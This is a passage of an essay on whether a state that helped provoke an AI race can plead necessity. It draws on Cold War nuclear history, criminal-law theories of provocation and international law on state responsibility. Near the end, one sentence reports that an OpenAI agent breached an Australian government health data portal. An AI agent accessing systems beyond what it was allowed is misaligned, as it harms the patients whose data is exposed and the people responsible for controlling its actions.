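Safeguards can get worse even if the dates stay the same. A frightened Southland might still finish in month 48 but spend the last six months making its system more powerful instead of checking it. Northland would keep its lead but face a more dangerous foreign system, and it would have helped create the danger it might cite as a reason to rush.

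The plea of necessity has to cover only acceleration, not the existence of an AI industry, so a state's effect on the race's speed and safeguards matters most here. A state may show that the race was coming and still fail the test of prior fault if its blameworthy conduct sped up the race or weakened safeguards. A state's conduct can also slow AI development, as the American chip controls have probably done in China so far.

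### Stalin and the atomic bomb

Archives and memoirs later showed what the other side was doing in some Cold War cases. The Soviet Union began work on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, before anyone had exploded one, so the bombing of Hiroshima did not cause the Soviet project. But the project was short of money and materials until August 1945. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) describes the historian David Holloway's finding that Stalin then told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, "Ask for whatever you like." The end of the war also freed resources, which explains some of the change. Still, Stalin reportedly told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power, and he wanted a bomb in the shortest possible time.

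American work also helped the Soviet Union by giving it something to copy. By some estimates, spies in the American project saved Soviet scientists about two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American project therefore sped up a Soviet bomb that was probably coming anyway.

The Americans built the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed Germany was building one. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The article defends the scientists who pressed for the American project in 1942, given how little they knew. A government can therefore be sincerely certain that its rival will race regardless, even after the rival has given up.

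### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Within weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice.

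The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October and unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but it saw no limit to the size of the explosion and no use for it that would spare civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit itself never to build the bomb. They did not count on Stalin to do the same, and wrote that if the Russians built a hydrogen bomb and used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply.

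The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, would have made the commitment conditional. They proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to be sure it worked, and other countries could probably detect the test.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and when they all nodded, he said, "In that case, we have no choice."

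Truman's plea of necessity rested on the wrong question. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, but the counterfactual test is whether it would have built one if the United States had held back.

The Soviet evidence still mostly supports him. In September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested to Kurchatov that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction (Goncharov, *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*). In June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's announcement, Soviet officials assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, to study a hydrogen bomb (American Institute of Physics, *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*). According to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Soviet leaders needed no persuading, whereas the American physicist Edward Teller had to campaign for the hydrogen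 bomb.

Sakharov, the chief designer of the Soviet weapon and later a dissident, judged in his memoirs that Stalin would not have answered American restraint in kind. He thought Soviet leaders would have taken even a temporary American decision to stop as a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. Holloway, who worked from Soviet documents and interviews, also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated. Amok Dispatch, a book catalogue, gives his reason as Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality" in its summary of his history.

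Sakharov was 28 in 1950 and did not advise Stalin, so his judgement is an informed guess about men he worked under. He also believed all his life that his work on the bomb had been necessary, which would have been harder to believe if American restraint could have made the bomb avoidable. But he came to despise the system he had served and had no wish to flatter it.

The Federation of American Scientists takes nearly the opposite view, that the Soviet Union built its hydrogen bomb on hearing of Teller's project. If that means the programme Truman ordered in 1950, the dates rule this out. The claim is more plausible if it means Teller's early research at Los Alamos, because the spy Klaus Fuchs passed that research to Moscow and the design Tamm's group first received was derived from it. Even then, Goncharov found that Soviet scientists developed many of the important ideas independently. Americans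 could not have settled the question at the time. As late as 1954, in an essay later published as Bethe (1988), the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the Soviet Union had no hydrogen bomb programme in 1949.

Sakharov's judgement concerns a unilateral American halt. It does not settle how Stalin would have responded to an offer of the Fermi-Rabi pledge, under which an American president could have resumed work as soon as American instruments detected a Soviet test. Stalin would have had less to gain by cheating and less reason to suspect a trick. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly among the options his advisers gave him, but that they should also have offered him a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Nobody proposed one to Truman, and the two governments never discussed the alternatives. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would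 have agreed. The case therefore gives fairly good evidence that Stalin would have exploited unilateral restraint, but almost none about how he would have responded to a bargain.

The American hydrogen bomb programme may have sped up the Soviet one. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen bomb device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, more limited design in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the 1952 explosion spurred on Soviet scientists by showing them that such a bomb was possible. He thought their full hydrogen bomb would probably have come later without Truman's order. He also calculated that if the United States had waited to start until the Soviet test of 1953, it would at worst have finished at about the same time as the Soviet Union. York's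 dates are estimates, and it is hard to know whether the American crash programme produced the key idea of 1951 or just happened to be under way when it came. But if he is right, the United States hastened the threat that Truman gave as his reason for going ahead.

The Soviet programme's disregard for safety owed much less to American conduct. Shortly before the test of August 1953, a physicist with training in meteorology pointed out that the fallout would reach people living near the site. Nobody had considered this, and the authorities had to move thousands of them in a hurry. Haste may have played a part, but prisoners had built the secret town where Sakharov worked, and Stalin's government had been careless with lives even without an American threat.

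### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviets had tested the first one in 1957 and then used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik. American intelligence forecast that they could have several hundred missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about his rockets, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

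The missile gap favoured the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later wrote that in 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The declassified intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, still far below the hundreds that officials had feared. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that the American rush to build missiles was unnecessary and brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

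The United States kept building missiles after it learned that its fear was mistaken, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 missile submarines. That fear therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Desmond Ball's 1980 history attributes the programme's size largely to bargaining between the White House, the armed services and Congress.

The American build-up probably affected the Soviet one. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced how far ahead the United States was, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev secretly placed medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and had to withdraw them. Afterwards a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the Soviet Union would never let itself be caught like that again. The Soviet ICBM force overtook the American one around 1970 and continued to grow.

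The Soviet Union would certainly have built ICBMs without American provocation, because it was working on better ones before Kennedy took office, and Khrushchev wanted missiles so that he could shrink the army. American superiority more plausibly affected how many the Soviets built and how soon.

### McNamara and Wohlstetter

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the American build-up, gave the best-known account of it in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He argued that whatever the two sides intended, an increase in one side's nuclear forces, or even a realistic prospect of one, would necessarily trigger a reaction by the other. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and applied it to his own decisions. In 1961 he had seen no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a large force, but he could not rule it out, so he expanded the American force as a precaution.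 He said that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, and that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to it. He ended the speech by announcing a new defence against Chinese missiles.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had also worked at RAND, attacked this account in two articles for *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He argued that if the arms race worked as McNamara described, American officials would have kept exaggerating the Soviet threat and spending more to meet it. He checked the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962. In about four out of five cases, the Soviet Union had deployed more missiles than the forecast's highest figure. American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than half since the late 1950s, and the total explosive power of the American arsenal had peaked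 around 1960. Wohlstetter concluded that the Soviet Union was building quickly but the United States was not racing with it.

Wohlstetter's figures are strong evidence against the idea that each American step was a response to a Soviet one. They are weaker evidence about Soviet motives, the issue for anyone who accuses the United States of provoking the build-up. Missiles take years to design and deploy, so a Soviet reaction to Kennedy's programme would have shown up in the late 1960s, when American spending was already falling. The forecasts he studied also start after the missile gap, the most famous American overestimate of Soviet forces.

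The Soviet Union kept building missiles after the United States stopped adding them, which is evidence against McNamara's argument, though not decisive evidence. A state that thinks it is behind will keep building until it catches up, and perhaps longer if its factories and generals have come to depend on the work. So the American build-up could have started a Soviet one that American restraint could no longer stop.

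### What carries over to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to call competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. But she argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, since nuclear policies that would fail for AI can also offer lessons.

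The effect of a demonstration probably carries over from the hydrogen bomb to AI. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee thought mankind would be better off without proof that a hydrogen bomb could work, and York's account of the 1952 test suggests why. An AI system that does something new also shows foreign engineers that it can be done, and publication or theft may show them how. In a work covered by Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying that even strict secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind, giving the leader little time to work on safety.

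AI differs from the hydrogen bomb because private companies have their own reasons to build it. Nobody could sell hydrogen bombs to the public, so without a rival state there would have been little reason to build one. If either China or the United States dropped out of AI, companies in the other country would still compete with one another for customers. Much of the present speed of AI development would therefore exist even if neither government had provoked the other, which helps both argue that they did not cause the race. But a state cannot plead necessity to justify speed that comes from the pursuit of profit.

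Satellites could count missile silos by the early 1960s, but the forecasts were still wrong. With AI, even current abilities are hard to measure. Rankings of models depend on the test, and a company can keep its best system private. Data centres are visible, but they show only how much computing a country could do, not what it is used for. Missy Cummings, an expert on AI and the military quoted in the Bulletin article, points out that a country could fake an advance and lead others to chase abilities that nobody has. Belief in an AI gap might therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

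The difficulty of detection also weakens the parallel with the Fermi-Rabi pledge. Instruments could detect a hydrogen bomb test from thousands of miles away. Training a dangerous model produces no such signal, so an agreement on AI would need access to data centres or to records of how companies use their chips.

Sakharov's judgement about Stalin applies least well to the AI race. The Soviet Union would probably have exploited American restraint in 1950, but in 1963 it joined a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1967 Sakharov urged its leaders to accept an American proposal that both sides give up missile defences. They rebuffed him, but in 1972 they signed a treaty with the United States limiting those defences. Whether China would race regardless may likewise depend on who leads it and on what the United States offers.

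### Telling a provoked race from one that was coming

Historians needed about forty years and the opening of Soviet sources to reach even a partial answer about 1950. Chinese records are closed, and governments have to decide now. Some observations would still help distinguish between the two explanations, and the same observations could also help test a Chinese claim that the United States was always going to race.

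| What to look for | If the race was provoked | If it was coming regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rival speeds up | Mainly in the fields under pressure, soon after the pressure | Across AI, including fields the pressure did not touch |
| Other countries | Those under no pressure speed up much less | They speed up about as much |
| Easing the pressure | The rival may slow down | The rival carries on at the same pace |
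| Safety rules | The rival drops them after the provocation and cites it | The rules were weak before, or stay as they were |
| A fair, verifiable offer of mutual limits | The rival negotiates seriously | The rival refuses, or cheats when it can |

Chinese firms turned to domestic chip suppliers after the American chip controls, but the evidence on AI models is harder to interpret because ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the controls. Separating the two causes would require comparing China with countries such as France and South Korea, which faced no comparable American restrictions. If companies there expanded their work on AI models as sharply as China's did, relative to their size, the technology itself probably caused most of the Chinese surge.

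If a rival slowed down after the United States relaxed its controls, that would strongly suggest that the controls had been driving it. Continued racing would prove little, because a state can stay afraid after the threat has eased. Soviet missile production, for example, may have continued after the American build-up ended.

Safety rules may be the most useful evidence in the short run, because governments have to publish many of them. China has kept its security assessments for generative AI as American pressure has grown, but rules on the dangers of very powerful systems might change without public notice.

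Offering mutual limits would be the most direct test of Chinese intentions, a test Truman never ran. Either side could make such an offer through the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing, for example a limit on the largest training runs with inspectors at the data centres. A refusal would be strong evidence that the other government meant to race regardless, but only if the terms were fair. China could reject an offer that locked in an American lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, even if it would have accepted equal limits.

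## Whether the contribution was a fault, and whose

A state can speed up its rival without doing anything wrong. If an American university publishes a better way to train AI models, Chinese companies will use it, but nobody would call the publication a fault. To blame a state for worsening a race, we need to show that its officials could have foreseen the rival's reaction. We also need to show either that they had a less provocative way to protect the same interest, or that their reasons were weak or insincere. So a government with good reasons can still be at fault if it chose a needlessly provocative method.

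The law professor Kimberly Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, sets similar conditions for people who provoke others into attacking them. She discusses a judge's example of a white supremacist who shouts racial abuse at a civil rights leader's funeral and, when the mourners rush at him, shoots several of them. The mourners are wrong to attack him, because insults do not justify violence, but Ferzan thinks he has lost the right to defend himself. On her account, provocateurs lose this right only if they knowingly risk an attack without justification or excuse, and only against the kind of attack they foresaw.

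Ferzan does not extend this rule to necessity. She thinks someone who recklessly starts a fire should still destroy property to make a firebreak, and should answer for having started the fire. Her theory therefore helps decide whether a contribution was a fault, but not what a state at fault loses.

### What officials could have foreseen

Researchers warned about race rhetoric and trade restrictions four years before the main American chip controls. In February 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh published a paper on race rhetoric that shared the best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics. They warned that the race narrative could encourage corner-cutting on safety and make conflict more likely, and they explored other ways to describe AI that might encourage cooperation. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's stated ambition to lead the world.

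Meserole came closer to predicting what Washington would do, since in November 2018 he warned about strict export controls combined with a bigger effort at home. But he also ruled out fully open trade, because each country was too suspicious to depend more on the other's technology. He preferred selective controls, but thought even these could go wrong if governments had no principle for deciding which goods to restrict.

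In spring 2019, *Killer Apps*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the narrative of an AI arms race misread the risks and created new ones. But CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had predicted many AI arms races among many countries and called a face-off between the United States and China unlikely. An official who accepted that prediction could reasonably have doubted that any one American measure would matter much.

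No official appears to have answered these papers directly, but the national commission on AI that Eric Schmidt chaired took up part of the problem in its final report of March 2021. It recommended keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's and opening a dialogue with Beijing on how AI might destabilise a crisis. In 2022 Sullivan in effect answered that China was already determined to overtake the United States. By 2025, Katzke and Futerman had added a warning about superintelligence, and Vance and Hegseth were arguing that slowing down would be more dangerous than hurrying.

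A published warning does not prove that anyone in government read it, and Ferzan requires actual awareness of the risk. She thinks someone who uses a racial slur without knowing what it means should still be able to defend himself against the attack that follows. The committee that annulled the Enron award left open whether the legal bar on contributing states requires recklessness or only negligence. Negligence seems the fairer standard for governments. A foreign ministry employs people to predict how other countries will react, and if ignorance were a defence, a government could protect its necessity plea by not asking them.

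Sullivan probably knew enough to meet even Ferzan's standard. Months before BIS extended the controls, he denied Beijing's claim that they were a "technology blockade".

But although officials could easily predict that China would try to replace American chips, it was much harder to predict whether the controls would make China less careful with AI, and there is little sign that they have. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a formal model to examine when a country that is behind will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up, and so does one that is far behind. A very hostile laggard close to the leader cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. Chip controls can make China more hostile and also keep it further behind, so we can't infer from the model whether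 they make corner-cutting more likely.

### Whether a milder policy would have worked

The most obvious alternative in October 2022 was to deny chips only to the Chinese military. That was hardly practical because American officials no longer believed they could tell military buyers from civilian ones, and Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion was partly to blame. Returning to the old "sliding scale," under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, would have alarmed Beijing less. But if AI was about to become decisive, it would also have given the Chinese military better chips when they mattered most.

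Other changes would have required the United States to give up much less. It could have imposed the same controls and named the Chinese concessions that would end them, opened a channel for sharing information, as Meserole had recommended, or done both. The two commerce ministries agreed to exchange information on enforcing export controls only in August 2023, and American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have accepted either arrangement in 2022, but Washington could have offered them without loosening the controls.

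Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, suggests, as a further inducement, letting countries that fear falling behind use the best AI models under supervision, on secure hardware that the developers control. She wants the United States to keep its lead and sees this as a way to make the lead less frightening. But a government that has just lost its chip supply might not trust a service that Washington could also cut off.

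### The defence that the threat was real

Defenders of the controls can argue that the measures responded to a real military threat, and that a lawful protective measure does not become a fault because a rival resents it. The PLA was openly planning to use AI in war. CNAS's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) described military competition over AI among the United States, China and Russia as obvious, though it also judged that the United States was ahead.

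Ferzan's theory supports part of this defence. Suppose a bully threatens to shoot a woman if she ever leaves her house. If she goes out and has to kill him to save herself, she keeps her right of self-defence, even though she knew the risk. Otherwise the bully could take away her liberty just by threatening her. Ferzan also discusses a neighbour who flies into a rage at the colour of someone's house. If provoking any foreseeable reaction were a fault, the most easily offended state would decide what every other state could do.

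The comparison with the bully has limits. The woman goes out on her own business, while chip controls are aimed at the rival, and Sullivan openly praised their power to weaken an adversary. The bully's response is also a serious crime, whereas China's main response to the controls was to build its own chip industry, which wrongs nobody and can hardly be called bullying. The defence is better suited to reactions that would be wrong, such as releasing dangerous AI without checks or invading Taiwan to seize its chip factories. Washington should not have to give up a justified control because Beijing might respond in such a way.

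A government can weigh such reactions only if it tries to see its own conduct from the other side. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, call the ability to do this security dilemma sensibility. It includes understanding another state's fear and "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". Their example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who came to see that Soviet forces frightened the West and offered to eliminate the most threatening deployments.

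Booth and Wheeler define this as an intention and a capacity, and calling it a duty is a further step. The best argument for that step is that only the state causing the fear can change its own behaviour. The duty would be modest, because a government could still impose controls it knew would frighten Beijing, provided that it had tried to find a less frightening version and had good reasons for rejecting it. Sullivan's remark about a blockade shows that he knew Beijing's view, but he dismissed it without offering anything to change it.

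Someone who thinks that China is simply an aggressor could reply that the duty does not apply. Booth and Wheeler say that once a state judges its rival a definite threat, it faces a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. But they add that the judgement may be wrong, and that acting on it can create hostility neither side intended. Being certain does not release a government from the duty, because the duty is meant to guard against misplaced certainty. Even if the judgement were correct, the rival's fear would still matter, since by Glaser's account a state can be both greedy and insecure.

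### Weak and insincere reasons

The strongest reason for the October 2022 controls was to keep advanced chips away from weapons programmes. That reason supports some of the later policy, but it does not require the largest possible lead in technologies that civilians also use. It is also hard to reconcile with the decision in the summer of 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 for a share of the revenue, since a government that thought the chip would arm the PLA should not have sold permission to export it. Lutnick's aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology is a different, commercial reason, though perhaps a sincere one. But weak reasons for loosening the controls in 2025 do not show that the reasons for imposing them in 2022 were insincere.

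A state would be most clearly at fault if it provoked a race to have an excuse for racing. Finkelstein and Katz, in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, ask whether the law should allow a defence that someone contrived, or merely anticipated. Anticipating a defence seems very different from contriving one. Ferzan points out that someone may become an ambulance driver because she wants to speed through red lights with good reason. But Ferzan condemns the hero of the film *Death Wish*, who poses as an easy victim so that he can kill the muggers who attack him, because he takes over the state's job of punishing criminals. No evidence suggests that officials in Washington or Beijing set out to provoke a race as a pretext. Some surely anticipated that their rival's reaction would help them argue for bigger budgets, but that alone is no worse than the ambulance driver's motive.

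Threats can also be insincere, such as a president's boasts of dominance at election time. Most theories of self-defence hold that an aggressor who is only bluffing keeps his rights, because he poses no real threat. Ferzan's *The Bluff* argues instead that insincere acts can change a person's rights and duties. If so, a government that frightened its rival for electoral reasons couldn't avoid fault by saying it never meant its threats. Beijing should still discount campaign speeches, but it should take the opening line of an official plan more seriously.

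### A government that inherits the policy

The Argentine tribunals treated the state as answerable for all its governments. A newly elected president can object that he should not be blamed for decisions he opposed, and that he has less incentive to correct the fault if he inherits all of it whatever he does.

The main argument for inherited responsibility is that states rely on each other's continuity. They expect new governments elsewhere to honour old treaties and pay old debts. Booth and Wheeler ask how Chinese leaders, even if they trust one American administration not to use missile defences for an attack, could be sure of the next. If each government could disown its predecessors' acts and promises, other states would have little reason to rely on a promise of restraint.

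Both arguments can be right if we separate the state's fault from the blame particular officials deserve. Suppose Northland bans chip sales to Southland without offering any terms for lifting the ban. The opposition Harbour Party votes against the ban and warns parliament that Southland will respond by speeding up its AI development. Southland does speed up, and now expects to finish building a powerful AI system in month 39 instead of month 48. Harbour then wins an election.

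When the new government takes office, Northland is at fault but the new ministers are not. Lifting the ban at once would give Southland more chips and might not restore its trust, so the ministers have a respectable reason to keep it for now. They could offer to lift it in return for inspected limits on both countries' AI projects, which would probably win back four months. They don't, because they fear looking weak. A year later they extend the ban to rented computing power, and Southland responds by bringing its date forward to month 37.

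Northland has now brought the danger forward by 11 months. The old government is responsible for nine of them. Harbour is responsible for six, which are the two it added and four of the earlier nine that it could have recovered but did not. The two shares add up to 15 because both governments are to blame for those four months.

Harbour's record in opposition shows that the ministers did not choose the original ban, but also that they knew what a ban would do. Under Ferzan's test of awareness, they may therefore be worse placed than their predecessors, who could perhaps say they had not expected Southland to react so strongly.

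Trump's position resembles Harbour's, though part of the policy he inherited dates from his own first term, when his administration restricted sales to particular Chinese companies. His second administration has both loosened and extended Biden's countrywide controls. He can fairly disclaim responsibility for the October 2022 rule, but not for its latest extension.

### When companies do the provoking

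Much of the American talk of a race came from companies seeking contracts or lighter rules. In international law, a state is not normally responsible for what private citizens or companies do, unless it directs or controls the conduct or later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation, and the ICJ held that his endorsement made it an act of the Iranian state.

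By analogy, a chief executive's warning about China is his own act until officials make it theirs. In Werner's explanation of how this happens, a claim that something threatens a nation's existence justifies extraordinary measures only if its audience accepts it. She thinks American companies aimed their warnings at Washington but Beijing heard them too. She also notes that in a 2024 newspaper article OpenAI's Sam Altman used "we" for both himself and the United States.

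The US government had a much clearer duty to check executives' claims before basing policy on them than to correct those claims in public, and its intelligence agencies were well placed to do the checking. Someone could still fault Washington for not correcting them, since Chinese officials may not be able to tell a company's sales pitch from national policy. But the government can't forbid executives to exaggerate, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to rebut every speech.

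Beijing has more trouble distancing itself from its companies. It has claimed a say in what they do through party cells and golden shares, so foreigners can reasonably take its silence as approval. Legally, that influence would not make every statement by Alibaba an act of the Chinese state. But if Alibaba's chief executive announces that superintelligence is the final goal and the government says nothing, American officials have reason to wonder whether he speaks for the government too.

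### When both states are at fault

The tests give mixed results for each country. These judgements are rough, and people who see the Chinese military threat differently will disagree with some of them.

| Conduct | Foreseeable reaction | A milder course | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, 2022 | China replaces American suppliers | Terms for lifting them, and talks from the start | Strong on weapons, weaker on the largest possible lead |
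| American talk of winning a race | Chinese advocates of caution lose ground | Talk of ordinary competition | Weak |
| American rule on rented computing, 2026 | China doubts American promises | Consulting Beijing first | Fairly strong, since it closed a gap in earlier rules |
| China's 2017 AI plan | Foreign alarm about its timetable and military aims | Keeping civilian and military aims apart | Strong on industry |
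| Military-civil fusion | Foreigners suspect every Chinese firm | Inspections of how firms use imports | Fairly strong on defence |
| Chinese rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Buyers look for other suppliers | Restrictions aimed only at the United States | Strong on retaliation, weak on harm to others |

If both states in an AI race were at fault, the question of who started it has no useful answer, because each can always point to an earlier act by the other. Booth and Wheeler describe a similar sequence over missile defence. American plans for a shield worried China. In 2007 China tested an anti-satellite weapon, and it could easily defend the test as a response to those plans. The test then deepened American suspicion of China's intentions in space.

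The argument that the two faults cancel out has some force between the two governments. If each knowingly provoked the other, neither is in a good position to complain about the other's hurry. But an agreement between them to overlook each other's faults could not bind Kenya or Brazil, which provoked nobody and still face the danger.

One state's fault also does not reduce the other's blame. Ferzan contrasts criminal law with compensation, where courts divide a fixed sum between the people responsible, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for another. A criminal court can hold two people fully responsible for the same killing. Compensation for countries harmed by an AI accident would have to be divided between the states responsible, but each state can be fully to blame for cutting safety tests.

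Provocation can still reduce a state's blame, because the provoked state faces a danger it would not otherwise have faced and has fewer good choices as a result. China could fairly claim this after October 2022, when it had lost its chip supply and nobody had offered terms for restoring it. Its claim would be weaker if it turned down a fair offer. In criminal law, provocation may turn murder into manslaughter partly because the killer had lost self-control, but that reason barely applies to a commerce ministry that spends months drafting an export rule.

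## What a state that helped create the danger may still plead

Suppose a state did something blameworthy, its rival raced harder because of it, and the state now gives the rival's speed as its reason for taking risks it would otherwise refuse. There are four plausible answers to whether it can still plead necessity: it loses the plea altogether, it keeps the plea but must answer for having created the danger, it keeps the plea only for the least dangerous response, or it loses the plea until it has tried to undo the harm.

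Robinson (1985) surveyed American criminal law in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* and found versions of most of these rules, with little consistency among them. The Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal laws, handled the problem differently in each of the five defences he compared.

Citizens of the state at fault can object that their government's mistake should not leave them undefended. A child born in Ohio in 2023, for example, had no part in the chip controls of 2022. But people in third countries such as Kenya can object that they bear some of the risk of a race they did nothing to provoke, and that a good plea by the state imposing that risk does not reduce it.

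### Losing the plea

In 1985, Colorado law let a person plead that he had chosen the lesser evil, but only if the emergency arose "through no conduct of the actor". Robinson imagines a driver whose camper van has a defective muffler that starts a forest fire. To save a nearby town, the driver burns a strip of land as a firebreak. Under Colorado's wording he has no defence to a charge of arson, even if he had no idea that the muffler was faulty.

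Robinson thinks this rule is perverse. The driver has less reason to save the town if doing so makes him a criminal. A farmer who values his crop above the townspeople's lives could lawfully stop him from burning it. If a stranger helped him burn the field, the stranger would be acting rightly and the driver wrongly.

Forfeiture would have similar results between states. Suppose the United States had lost the plea of necessity and France had not. If both took the same step against the same Chinese threat, only the American step would be wrongful, though both would put Kenya at the same risk. China might also gain a right to retaliate against the United States, because international law lets an injured state take countermeasures against a wrongful act but not against one that necessity justifies.

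The citizens' objection is strongest in what the philosopher Michael Walzer called a supreme emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a government may override the rights of innocent people if the danger to its own people is imminent and monstrous. His example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when bombing German cities seemed to be its only means of hitting back at Nazi Germany. Neither condition depends on how the danger arose. Britain had helped Hitler by giving way over Czechoslovakia in 1938, but hardly anyone would say that the British people therefore lost their claim to a defence.

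Supreme emergencies are rare and temporary. Walzer thought that Britain's emergency had ended by 1942, when it had the Soviet Union and the United States as allies, and that most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that. He also thought that leaders who have to override the rights of the innocent are still guilty of doing so.

Trump's "deep second position" is nowhere near this threshold. A Chinese superintelligence that could permanently end self-government elsewhere might reach it, but nobody has shown that one is imminent. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly could reply that by the time the danger is imminent, it will be too late to act. That is a serious reply, but accepting it would let a government claim a supreme emergency every year until superintelligence arrived.

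The citizens' objection also assumes that racing protects them. If humans lose control of AI, people in Ohio will suffer along with people in Kenya. When acceleration adds more danger than it removes, denying a government the necessity plea does not deprive it of a way to protect anyone.

### Keeping the plea but answering for the danger

Robinson proposes judging what a person does in an emergency separately from his earlier conduct. If he meets the conditions of a defence, he keeps it even if he caused the emergency. The court then asks what he did to bring the emergency about and what he intended or foresaw at that time.

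The driver who didn't know his muffler was faulty would not be liable for the firebreak. A schemer who starts a forest fire so that he will have to burn his enemy's farm would be guilty of intentionally burning the farm, although he was right to burn it once the fire was spreading. A speeding driver who swerves into a grocery shop to avoid two pedestrians was right to swerve, but he may be liable for recklessly damaging the shop. Robinson adds that the schemer still has a strong incentive to save the town, since he may be held responsible for any deaths if it burns.

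This fully answers the citizens' objection, because the government may still do whatever is necessary to defend them. But it might hold the state responsible for very little. Robinson points out that someone can be reckless about exposing himself to threats without being reckless about having to injure a third person. By the same reasoning, the United States would be responsible only if its officials in October 2022 foresaw both a Chinese drive for chips and later American cuts to safety checks in response. Few people expected such cuts then, before ChatGPT had appeared. The officials who issued the chip rule of November 2026 are in a different position, because by then American politicians had for years been citing China as a reason to oppose safety rules.

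The proposal also depends on someone judging the earlier act. A criminal court can try the schemer for starting the fire, but no court is likely to try a government for provoking a race. And Robinson's schemer has finished starting his fire by the time he needs the firebreak, whereas a state that is still allowed to plead necessity may go on provoking its rival.

In international law, Article 27 of the articles on state responsibility comes closest to settling who pays. Under it, even a successful plea of necessity leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss" that the act caused. The International Law Commission explained that a state might otherwise shift the cost of protecting its own interests onto innocent third states.

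Domestic courts have sometimes applied a similar idea. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently, but it still made the shipowner pay $500. The dock's owner had done nothing to cause the trouble, and Kenya could say the same about the AI race.

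Article 27 does not require a state that pleads necessity to pay compensation. The CMS tribunal thought that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded, but the committee that reviewed the award replied that the article leaves the question open. The LG&E tribunal, which accepted Argentina's plea, awarded nothing for the period of the emergency. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its treaty partner even if necessity justified abandoning the dams, but few states have conceded this.

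Compensation also suits some harms better than others. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australian officials could add up the cost of repairing the portal and helping the patients, but they could not claim for the risk of a worse accident that has not happened.

Suppose that hasty testing in the United States creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost Kenya $10 billion. If the United States owed compensation only after an accident, Kenya would most likely suffer no loss and receive nothing. If the accident did happen, Kenya would have to collect $10 billion from a government that might dispute the cause. It would be fairer to Kenya if the United States paid the expected loss of $100 million into a fund beforehand. Neither arrangement would help if humans lost control of AI altogether, because money would then be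 useless.

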